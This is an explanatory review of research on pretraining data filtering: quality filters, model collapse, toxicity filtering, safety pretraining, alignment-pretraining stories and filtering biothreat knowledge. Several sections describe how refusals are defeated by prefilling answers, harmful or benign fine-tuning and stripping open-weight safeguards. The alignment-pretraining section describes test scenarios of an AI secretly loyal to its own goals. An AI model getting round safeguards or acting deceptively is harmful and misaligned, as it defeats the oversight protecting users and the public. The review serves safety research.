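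Developers often train image models for 30 or 40 epochs and language models for only three or four, so these exact figures don't carry over to text. The direction seems to. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked web pages by how well they matched a set of test tasks, then measured what share of them a developer should keep. The budget is in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication, and a training run uses roughly six for every parameter and token. On text that had already passed the RefinedWeb rules, the best share was

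percentage to keep ≈ 0.006 × FLOP^0.14.

At 10^23 FLOP, about the compute used to train the 7-billion-parameter DCLM model, the formula gives a best share of 10%. With a thousand times more compute, the best share rises to about 26%. On another web collection, Nemotron-CC, it was 30% at 10^23 FLOP and grew faster with compute.

### Training on everything

Mohri and colleagues took this trend to its extreme in May 2026 and asked whether a developer with enough computing power should filter at all. They compared datasets by the best result anyone could get from them, regardless of cost:

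*L\**(*D*) = the minimum, over model size *M* and training length *N*, of loss(*D*, *M*, *N*).

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't trained on. It is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

Nobody can train on all of Common Crawl until the loss stops improving, so the team trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens. They trained each model for longer and longer until it reached that point or they ran out of computing power. They measured loss on three other collections, two of filtered web text (one was FineWeb-Edu) and one of text written by a language model. None of these resembles raw web pages, so the unfiltered pool had no obvious advantage.

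The experiment on the smallest pool compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions, made with the stop-word, repetition, English, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline filters. With a 15-million-parameter model, filtering was clearly better. With 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered pool eventually beat all five filtered versions, and it did so sooner with larger models. Its best loss was 3.37, from a 1-billion-parameter model. Even that model was weak, since a loss of 3.37 means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 29.

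DCLM-Baseline keeps only about 14 million tokens of such a small pool, which may be too few to train a model. When Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, more than RefinedWeb had left, the unfiltered pool still gave better results.

The researchers then added two kinds of junk to the training data, random strings made from 10,000 invented words such as "hqovl" and real web pages with their words in random order. Either kind made the smallest model worse, but the random strings barely affected larger models, and the shuffled pages improved them. At 330 million parameters, models trained with up to several times as much shuffled text as real text overtook the model trained on the real text alone. A shuffled page about France still has "Paris" near "France", so a model can learn something from it. The one clear loss was in predicting the first token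 of a document, when the model can't yet tell whether the page is shuffled.

The team's explanation is that a large model has room to keep junk separate from everything else. They prove this for a very simple linear model that learns several unrelated tasks. When the model has too little capacity for all the tasks, its error includes a penalty for whatever doesn't fit, so junk tasks can crowd out useful ones. With enough capacity, the penalty is zero. Real language models are far more complicated, so the proof shows only that this behaviour is possible.

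### How much computing power this would take

As the unfiltered pool grows, the amount of training it needs to outperform RefinedWeb grows faster. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered pool overtook RefinedWeb after about one epoch on 670 million tokens, three on 2 billion and ten on 10 billion. With an 80-million-parameter model, the largest pool never overtook it. Mohri and colleagues fitted curves to these crossing points and extended them to the 240-trillion-token pool, assuming 600 training tokens per parameter in one case and four epochs in the other. Under both assumptions, the crossing falls near 10^30 FLOP.

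Based on models from 2025, they estimate that the largest training runs use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so reaching the crossing would take about 2,000 times as much compute. Newer training runs may already be larger. They also cite a forecast of 10^29 FLOP by 2030, which would still be only a tenth of the compute needed. On these numbers, no developer will reach the crossing this decade.

Using 10^30 FLOP to train on four epochs of 240 trillion tokens, or 960 trillion tokens in total, requires a very large model, with about 170 trillion parameters. Under the other assumption, a model with about 17 trillion parameters goes through the pool more than 40 times, well past the point where repetition usually stops helping.

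The curves fit the measured points closely, but the full pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample in the experiments and has a much larger share of duplicate pages. The team tested only one kind of model, without the midtraining and post-training that chatbots go through. For the large pools, they compared raw text only with text filtered by RefinedWeb, a fairly simple set of rules. A developer who also rewrites good pages with a language model, to get more text out of them, might not reach the crossing until much later, or at all.

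For now, the study supports loosening filters as compute budgets grow, which is consistent with the results on images and ranked web pages. It doesn't justify training on raw Common Crawl in 2026.

### What loss doesn't measure

A low loss means that a model predicts text well, which usually makes it more capable, but the two don't always improve together. Mohri and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which a quality classifier improved test scores without improving the loss on high-quality text. Their own question-and-answer tests showed roughly the same trends as the loss, with much more noise. None of those tests measured whether a model answers truthfully or refuses dangerous requests.

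They acknowledge that false text is an exception. A large model can disregard a page of random strings because it looks unlike other text. But a well-written article that says the capital of France is Copenhagen looks just like a correct one, and a bigger model will learn the false claim better.

They also work out when filtering helps with such errors. Suppose a share *p* of the relevant training pages gives the right answer, and the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the pages. If a filter keeps a share *r* of the right pages and *w* of the wrong ones, the probability of the right answer becomes

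*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*).

If 92% of pages are right (*p* = 0.92), a filter that keeps half of the right pages and a quarter of the wrong ones raises *p* to about 0.96. A harsh filter that keeps 2% of the right pages and 4% of the wrong ones lowers it to 0.85. How much a filter removes therefore matters less than how well it separates right pages from wrong ones. Most quality classifiers score pages mainly on style and subject, so slick misinformation may well get through more easily than a correct but hastily written forum answer.

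The team estimated how common false pages are by taking exam questions in four subjects, searching Common Crawl for pages with matching keywords, and having a language model judge them. Pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by at least twelve to one in every subject. In medical genetics, about one in thirteen of the pages that took a side was wrong. However, the team chose subjects with rare keywords, such as astronomy, and people seldom argue about these subjects. The ratio could be much worse for vaccines or elections, where people have a motive to publish falsehoods.

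### The "brain rot" experiments

A different experiment appears to show that ordinary junk does lasting damage. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) further trained four finished chat models on posts from Twitter, now X. The "junk" posts were short and popular, with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts and replies. The comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Each set contained only about 1.2 million tokens. Every model then got the same brief training in following instructions.

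The table shows results for one of the models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Higher is better in the first two score columns. The last column measures how readily the model complies with harmful requests, so lower is better.

| Training posts | Science questions | Long documents | Harmful-request risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| No junk | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
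| 50% junk | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 100% junk | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

The models trained on junk mostly failed by answering without reasoning first, as one might expect after training on one-line posts. This accounted for 84% of the Llama model's wrong answers on the science questions. Further training on 50,000 ordinary instructions helped, but the model still scored about 17 points below the original model on those questions.

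The experiment supports a weaker claim than the paper's title. Even the comparison posts made the model worse on all three measures, so part of the damage came from training a finished chatbot on tweets of any kind. Xing and colleagues also tried a second definition of junk, in which a language model sorted posts by content, and the risk score was then nearly the same after junk (84.4) as after good posts (83.8). When they separated length from popularity, short posts did most of the damage to safety, while popular posts did more damage to reasoning. Developers would struggle to decide from these results which posts to remove.

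These experiments don't really contradict the findings of Mohri and colleagues either. One team mixed junk into training from the start, while the other took a finished model and trained it further on almost nothing but junk. A 20% share of junk made almost no difference in the table. The experiments are better evidence for taking care in late training than for filtering pretraining data harshly. No independent team seems to have replicated them so far.

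### Training on the output of other models

Web pages increasingly contain text that language models wrote, and much of it is fluent enough to pass a quality filter. Shumailov and colleagues warned in 2023 of "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of earlier models get steadily worse.

The basic cause of model collapse is sampling. Suppose a word makes up one in a million of the words people write. If a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million words, there is a 37% chance that the word never appears. If it doesn't appear, a new model trained only on that text can't learn it, and neither can any later model in the chain. Rare facts and unusual ways of speaking disappear in the same way, so collapse reduces diversity as well as accuracy.

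*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports an experiment with small neural networks. When each generation trained only on the previous one's output, coverage of rare words fell to 4% of its starting value by the sixth generation. When 30% of the data was fresh human text, the decline stopped within two generations, but by then coverage had fallen to 41%. A pretrained language model lost variety more slowly than a calculation from word frequencies predicted, apparently because it could still draw on its earlier training.

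Most of these experiments throw away the old data at each generation. Developers have little reason to do so, and *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that keeping the original human text and adding each generation's output to it avoided collapse. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) supports this with theory. The simplest case is estimating an average. If each generation replaces the data, it adds a full new dose of random error, so after *G* generations the squared error is *G* times as large as at the start. If the data accumulates, the second generation's new sample is only half of the total and adds a quarter of a dose, the third adds a ninth, and so on. The sum

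1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The error grows by at most 64%, however many generations follow, even though human text becomes a vanishing share of the data.

Theorists still disagree about how far this protects real models. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that collapse persists in mixtures unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that larger models can suffer more. Part of the dispute is about what "collapse" means, as *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out. One side uses the word for error that grows without limit, while the other includes any lasting gap between a model trained on a mixture and one trained on the same amount of real data. Both can be right, since a 64% increase in error is bounded but still substantial. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) adds that accumulation protects well-behaved statistical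 models, but that some others collapse severely anyway.

The pool in the Bitter Lesson study dates from before 2023 and probably contains little machine-written text, so its results may not hold for newer crawls. Quality filters could also make model collapse worse. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* confirms earlier findings that diversity disappears faster when developers select the text to which a model assigns the highest probability. To prevent this, developers need to know which pages people wrote, and a quality score doesn't include that information.

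## Does removing harmful text, or adding good text, make a model behave better?

A well-written racist essay can easily pass a quality filter, so developers who want to influence how a model behaves also have to check for harmful text. They can delete a harmful page, mark it as harmful, have a language model rewrite it, or leave it in and add good examples elsewhere. Deletion is the oldest of these methods, and the first studies of it found both a benefit and a drawback.

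### Deleting toxic text

Early researchers mostly tried to reduce toxicity, which they defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that would make people leave a discussion. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned collection of web text. An automatic tool called Perspective gave each document a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and the team deleted every document above a threshold. Each model then continued every prompt in a large set 25 times. The last two columns show how often at least one of the 25 continuations was probably toxic.

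| Highest score allowed | Documents left | After toxic prompts | After harmless prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

Filtering made the models less toxic, but the strictest filter removed 78% of a collection in which only 0.6% of documents were probably toxic. Checking the model's output worked better. The team left the training data unfiltered, gave the model up to four attempts at each continuation, and used a second classifier to reject the toxic ones. This lowered the rates to 31% and 5%. Combining it with the strictest data filter lowered them to 8% and 1%.

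The filtered models also predicted text less well, especially text by or about marginalised groups. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found the same problem with methods that developers apply after pretraining. One method roughly doubled a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, on harmless tweets in the English typical of white Americans, and more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Xu and colleagues blame the labels these methods rely on. People who don't know African American English often mistake it for toxic language, and because many toxic comments attack minorities, words like "gay" and "Muslim" become associated with toxicity.

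*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found another drawback of filtering. According to *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, filtering made toxic output less likely but also made models worse at recognising toxicity and at generalising to new tasks. A model that can't recognise toxic text is not much use for moderating a forum, and it may also be harder to train not to produce such text.

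### Marking it instead

Korbak and colleagues tried to avoid this loss in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They kept the bad text but used control tokens, which are special tokens that mark what kind of text follows. One token comes before passages that people would approve of, and another comes before passages they would object to. The model learns to predict both kinds of text and to associate each with its token. When people use the finished model, the developer puts the "good" token at the start of the text, so that the model continues with the kind of writing that usually followed that token in training.

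*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in models with around 100 million parameters, this method led to less toxic text than fine-tuning after ordinary pretraining. Those models are tiny by current standards, but the method shows that a model can learn what bad text looks like without producing it by default.

### Why more toxic data can help

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, deliberately added toxic text to training data. They trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, for totals of 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture. Up to a share of 20%, more 4chan text made the models more toxic. It also made them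 better at recognising toxicity and easier to steer away from it.

The proposed explanation is geometric. A language model represents a concept roughly as a direction in a space of numbers. It has far more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Li and Chen's team measured this overlap with a quantity they call entanglement:

*E_i* = the largest value of |*v_i* · *v_j*| over all other concepts *j*.

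Here *v_i* is an arrow of length 1 pointing in the direction of concept *i*. The entanglement is 0 if the arrow is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with religion, pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity also moves it 8 units along the religion direction, which might stop it from discussing religion sensibly. With an entanglement of 0.4, the same push would move it only 4 units along that direction.

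The team first tested this on a tiny network that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. Patterns that were rare in its training data were more entangled than the others, and adding examples of them reduced the entanglement. In the larger models, simple classifiers applied to the network's internal activity detected toxicity more accurately when 4chan text made up 25% of the model's training data. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but more parts of the network were very good at detecting toxicity.

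The team then steered the model by shifting the activity of 30 of those parts away from the toxic direction while the model was writing. The table shows toxicity scores on two standard tests and the loss on ordinary web text, and lower is better for all of them.

| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
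| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

With light steering, the 4chan model is less toxic than the clean model with medium steering, and its loss is lower. Its advantage is less clear with heavier steering. At a loss of about 2.85 to 2.88, it is far less toxic than the clean model on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on the other test. The 4chan model's lowest toxicity scores come with a loss of 3.23, so it is much worse at predicting text by that point.

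Preference tuning, which is more common in practice than steering, also worked better on the model trained with 10% 4chan text. After the same tuning, that model scored 13.0 on RealToxicityPrompts and the clean model scored 29.7, at almost the same loss. Supervised fine-tuning worked only slightly better on the model with 4chan text (25.8, against 28.0 for the clean model).

Li, Chen and colleagues say that they have definitively answered whether to filter toxic data, but that claim is far too strong for a study of one forum and such small models. Without steering or tuning, the added posts made the model more toxic, so a developer who released the base model would be giving people a worse one. The result may also be specific to toxicity, which is mainly a manner of speaking. A model can learn to recognise abuse and then avoid it, but one that learns to recognise working instructions for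 a weapon may well learn the instructions too.

### Rewriting harmful pages

Maini and colleagues tested deleting, rewriting and marking harmful text, as well as adding examples, with models of 1.7 billion parameters. Two classifiers rated web pages for harm, with 0 the safest. The team had Llama 3.1, a chat model from Meta, rewrite pages rated 1 to 3 so that they explained the harm. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The team turned pages rated 4 or 5 into dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and gets a polite refusal with a reason, then turned those dialogues into articles it called moral education.

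After pretraining, every model learned to follow instructions and to refuse nearly all harmful requests. To test how durable the refusals were, the team then trained the models a little more on school mathematics problems, because harmless training of this kind is known to weaken refusals. The table shows the attack success rate afterwards, which is the share of harmful requests that the model complied with.

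| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Deleting all text rated above 0 made the model slightly less safe than leaving the data unfiltered. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. Each later step improved safety, but because the steps were cumulative, the results don't show how well moral education would have worked alone. Llama 3.1 had also been through safety training, so the new model may have picked up some of its caution by imitating text that Llama 3.1 wrote.

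Finally, the team inserted a warning token at random points in unsafe passages. When the finished model writes, a program called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations, checks the probability that the warning token comes next in each, and discards the half with the highest probabilities. With the warning tokens and SafeBeam, the attack success rate fell to about 8%. When the team introduced the token only during fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining, the rate was about 30%. The token probably doesn't account for the whole gap, because the model with the 8% rate seems to have also been trained on the rewritten pages and refusals.

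Usefulness appears to decline only slightly. Scores on standard tests were about the same as for ordinary pretraining. The paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in needless refusals, although its test with 300 harmless requests on sensitive topics found none.

### When to start

The same research group then asked whether a model should see this material from the beginning. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and warning tokens at the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. The models saw only safe pages until then, and one model did so throughout.

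With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest right after pretraining, and the model trained only on safe pages was the least safe. After further training on mathematics, starting at 20% was best. SafeBeam worked best when the training data included the warning token from the start, presumably because the model had more time to learn what the token meant.

Models that started later also saw less safety material, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. But quantity alone can't explain the results with ordinary generation, where the model that saw the most safety material wasn't the safest. Starting early didn't make the model less useful. Its average accuracy on seven standard tests was 37.2% when it started at once, compared with 35.6% to 36.7% for the other models.

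### Practising the way back from unsafe text

When a whole page is rewritten, the model never sees the harmful part, but a chatbot has to respond well to whatever a user types, including abuse. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) addresses this with a method called self-improving pretraining, which splits each document into an opening and the 128 tokens that follow. If the text is unsafe, an existing chat model rewrites only those 128 tokens, so the new model practises continuing unsafe text safely. As the new model improves, it also writes its own continuations, a judge model scores them, and training reinforces the best.

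The team trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. The quality column shows how often a judge preferred these models' continuations of ordinary text to those of an existing Llama 2 model of the same size.

| Training method | Safety score | Preferred for quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pretraining | 85.2 | 1.3% |
| Rewritten continuations | 96.7 | 1.6% |
| Rewritten and own continuations, with a judge | 97.5 | 32.4% |

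Almost all of the safety improvement came from the rewriting, while the judge mainly improved text quality. In another experiment, the team continued training the existing Llama model with 16 attempts at each continuation. Its safety score rose from 76.9 to 91.1, and its average on standard tests from 47.6 to 49.1. This method requires extra computing power because the new model has to write all 16 attempts and the judge assesses each of them several times.

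A safety score means little without a measure of quality, because a model that can barely write coherently seldom writes anything dangerous. The model with ordinary pretraining from scratch scored 85.2 on safety, well above the existing Llama model's 76.9, but lost nearly every quality comparison with it. One version of the method collapsed into strings of meaningless words, which the judge counted as safe.

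### Unsafe answers from safe data

A model can also work out harmful answers from harmless text. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using invented facts about drugs and their effects. In their setup, saying what a given drug does counts as harmless, even if the effect is dangerous, because patients need to know about side effects. Naming a drug that produces a given effect counts as harmful only if the effect is dangerous, since that would help a poisoner.

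The team deleted all text of this last kind and trained a small, 135-million-parameter model on the rest. The model still learned that drug B leads to heart failure. From the good effects, it also learned to go from an effect back to a drug. Combining the two gives the poisoner's answer, which appeared nowhere in the training data.

After safety training, the model refused direct requests. But when an attacker wrote the first word of its answer, it gave a harmful answer 30.6% of the time, and 43.2% of the time after further harmless training. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings was worse than deleting them, with rates of 43% and 62%. Also deleting every mention of a dangerous effect cut both rates almost to zero, but it lowered accuracy on safe questions from about 73% to 54%.

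The paper's own method trains the model to check its own output. A small classifier inserts the label "safe" or "unsafe" after every hundred words or so of the training text, and the text ends at the first "unsafe" label. In the artificial world, this reduced the two attack rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, while accuracy on safe questions was 75%.

The team then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model in the same way on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. When attackers fine-tuned it on harmful answers, it complied with 7% of harmful requests, compared with more than 75% for a model with ordinary pretraining and standard safety training. Putting the verdicts in pretraining as well as post-training, rather than only in post-training, raised the share of unsafe answers the model caught from 80% to 91%, though slightly more of its alarms were false.

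However, the rate stays at 7% only if the company running the model mixes about 30 of its own training examples into any data a customer submits for fine-tuning and makes every answer begin with a safety check. Without these measures, the rate rose to 79.5%. Anyone who downloads the model can leave them out, so the method offers little protection once a developer has released the parameters.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

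Text can also affect a model's behaviour by describing AI systems. The web contains many descriptions of AI that lies or seizes power, from science fiction to AI safety research. A chatbot that takes the role of "an AI assistant" might draw on these descriptions to predict what such an assistant would do. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment (misalignment means acting against the intentions of developers and users). Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

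Each model was pretrained on about 500 billion tokens and midtrained on about 50 billion, and the four main versions differed only in their training text about AI. The first used ordinary data. For the second, the team used a blocklist to remove documents that discussed AI or mentioned hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The blocklist cut 9.3% of the pretraining documents and 7.9% of the midtraining documents, and the team repeated some of the remaining documents to fill the gap. The other two versions used ordinary data plus synthetic documents about AI, which made up about 1% of the tokens and showed AI systems behaving badly in one version and well in the other.

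To measure behaviour, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions from material on AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers the model two actions, one of them misaligned but tempting. In one question, the model has to design its successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals.

For each of the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and podcasts, other language models wrote thousands of documents about AI systems in similar situations. The documents were news reports, research papers, stories and film plots that explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. The models wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks, so these test whether the effect carries over to new situations. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

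| Pretraining and midtraining data | Questions with matching documents | New questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples was far more effective than removing text about AI, and doing both gave about the same result as adding alone. The evidence that stories about bad AI make a model worse is weaker. Each question had two options, presented in both orders, so a model that guessed would choose the misaligned one half the time. Ordinary training already gave a rate close to that, 45%, and the bad stories raised it to 51%, which is no different from guessing. On the new questions, the stories made no difference. Removing AI text is better evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment, because it lowered the rate on both sets of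 questions.

All the models then had the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When the team also instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good stories made misaligned choices on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. The effect of the bad stories reversed, and the model trained on them now chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary data. This resembles the 4chan result, in which more exposure to bad behaviour made it easier to train away, but Tice and colleagues offer that only as a possible explanation. Post-training also made the model trained on good stories do slightly worse on the questions. The team thinks this is because the safety conversations dealt with misuse and toxicity, while the questions are about deception and power-seeking.

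Developers can use this method without training a new model from scratch. The team got most of the benefit by adding the good stories only in midtraining, or in a further run of a billion tokens at the end. After post-training, the model trained on the stories throughout made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time. The model trained on them only at the end used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens and made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time.

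The average score on seven standard tests fell from 49% to 45% for the model trained on the stories throughout, and to 47% for the two trained on them late. Tice and colleagues describe this drop as minimal, but some of the individual drops are larger. Accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55%, and on easy science questions from 85% to 74%. The late versions did not show the drop in science but lost six points on MMLU. The team trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

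The questions are also a weak test of behaviour, because a model that picks the better of two described actions may still act differently when it has real tools and a long task. Claude wrote the new questions in the same style as the others, so the model may have learned to recognise the kind of answer an exemplary AI gives. The good stories also failed to prevent the broad misalignment that can follow from fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

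### How the methods compare

Attack success rates from different papers can't be compared directly because the attacks differ so much. With SafeBeam, the model from *Safety Pretraining* complied with about 8% of harmful requests after its makers had trained it on mathematics. When Li, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on harmful answers, the figure was over 60%. They also found it less robust than their own model, but the two models had different training data, so the difference could have other causes. Only comparisons within a study are reasonably fair, and even some of those are incomplete.

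*Alignment Pretraining* has one of the better comparisons of removing and adding text, since its models had the same architecture, nearly the same number of tokens and identical post-training. Adding text worked better, but the added stories were written to match the test, while the blocklist removed nearly everything about AI, good or bad. A filter that removed only the worst examples might do better. *Safety Pretraining* also used the same setup for every model, and adding refusals and moral lessons again worked better than deletion.

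The fair comparisons between rewriting harmful text and deleting it have given mixed results. Rewriting was better in *Safety Pretraining* and worse in the artificial world of drugs. The most likely reason is that a rewritten page keeps its facts. This helps when a model needs to discuss a painful subject decently or recognise a request it should refuse, but does harm when an attacker wants the fact itself, such as the name of a poison.

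The case for marking is less settled. The cleanest test comes from the artificial world, where Li, Tang and colleagues used the same filtered text with and without their safety verdicts. The verdicts made the model much harder to attack, but the model was tiny and its facts were invented. In the larger experiments, marking was usually combined with other changes or with a special way of generating text.

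The evidence on behaviour favours keeping some harmful text in a form that shows the model what is wrong with it, and adding many examples of good conduct. Midtraining is a sensible place to try this first because mistakes there are much easier to fix than mistakes in pretraining. All of these models had fewer than seven billion parameters, and none went through the long reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. That training could strengthen or eliminate these effects.

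## Can filtering keep dangerous knowledge out of a model?

Teaching a model to behave well doesn't remove the facts it has learned. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still have learned the recipe, and anyone who gets past the refusal can obtain it. A developer could instead use a filter that judges the quality of text only by whether it is harmful, and remove the recipe before training so that the model never learns it.

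### Why ignorance might outlast a refusal

A company that runs its own model can train it to refuse requests, screen questions and answers, ban users, and withdraw a version that turns out badly, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Little of this works once a developer publishes the model's weights (its parameters). Users can then run the model on their own machines, switch off any separate screening program, and fine-tune the model as they like. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. A developer also can't recall a model after people have downloaded it. At the time of that review, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, more than three million times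 a month.

Fine-tuning defeats refusals easily because post-training seems to change how a model uses its knowledge more than the knowledge itself. Researchers have also tried to remove knowledge after pretraining, which is called unlearning. But attackers can usually restore it within a few hundred fine-tuning steps (updates of the model's parameters), as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance*. If a model never learned the material, the attacker has to teach it from scratch, which should take more data and computing power. A model's tamper resistance is how much data and computing power an attacker needs to give it the unwanted ability.

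### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien's team, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. Their filter had two stages, so that the check requiring more computing power ran on only a small share of the text. For the first stage, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. A program then searched every pretraining document for these terms and passed the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two of them. In the second stage, a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples assessed the content of the remaining documents, so a hospital's advice on washing hands might contain two of the terms and still pass. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computing power as training the model.

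The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, the last 50 billion of them in midtraining. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the "strong filter" model, the team skipped the classifier and deleted every document that the blocklist had flagged, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. The "weak filter" model used the same filtered pretraining data, but the team used the classifier to restore nearly half of the flagged midtraining documents. The results for both filtered models therefore reflect the crude blocklist more than the classifier.

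To measure dangerous knowledge without spreading it, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test written by experts. Its questions cover facts and laboratory techniques that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but they found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version in which the options are not shown together, and they check which answer the model rates as the most probable text.

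On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, with no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text, worked slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the harder version.

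To test resistance to tampering, the team fine-tuned each model on threat-related biology for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with only post-training safeguards. Circuit breaking, one such safeguard, failed quickly even when the team fine-tuned a model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, but the same training did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous topics.

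10,000 steps is still a modest obstacle in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attack on this scale would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable data. O'Brien's team expects the data to be harder to get, since the WMDP tests and their accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to create. Real weapons knowledge would be even harder to collect. Filtering also gathers the relevant documents in one place, so O'Brien's team did not release the text it had removed.

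The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information supplied in its prompt. The team built a test of 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models performed well, as did the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at this, and the combination was the best defence overall. But no defence withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

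The team also tried teaching the models false biology. Claude rewrote the threat-related documents to include errors, and the team mixed the rewritten versions into the midtraining data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

This seems to conflict with the finding in *Safety Pretraining* that deleting harmful text can make a model less safe. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering affects knowledge and conduct differently. Some exposure to bad conduct may help a model avoid it, but a scientific fact is precise and appears in relatively few documents, so a model that hasn't seen those documents can't easily work it out. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits most of the experiments so far.

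### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter must keep or discard a whole page, even if only a few of its sentences are dangerous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They point to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some French from short phrases quoted in English web pages. Dangerous knowledge might similarly get through a document filter in short passages.

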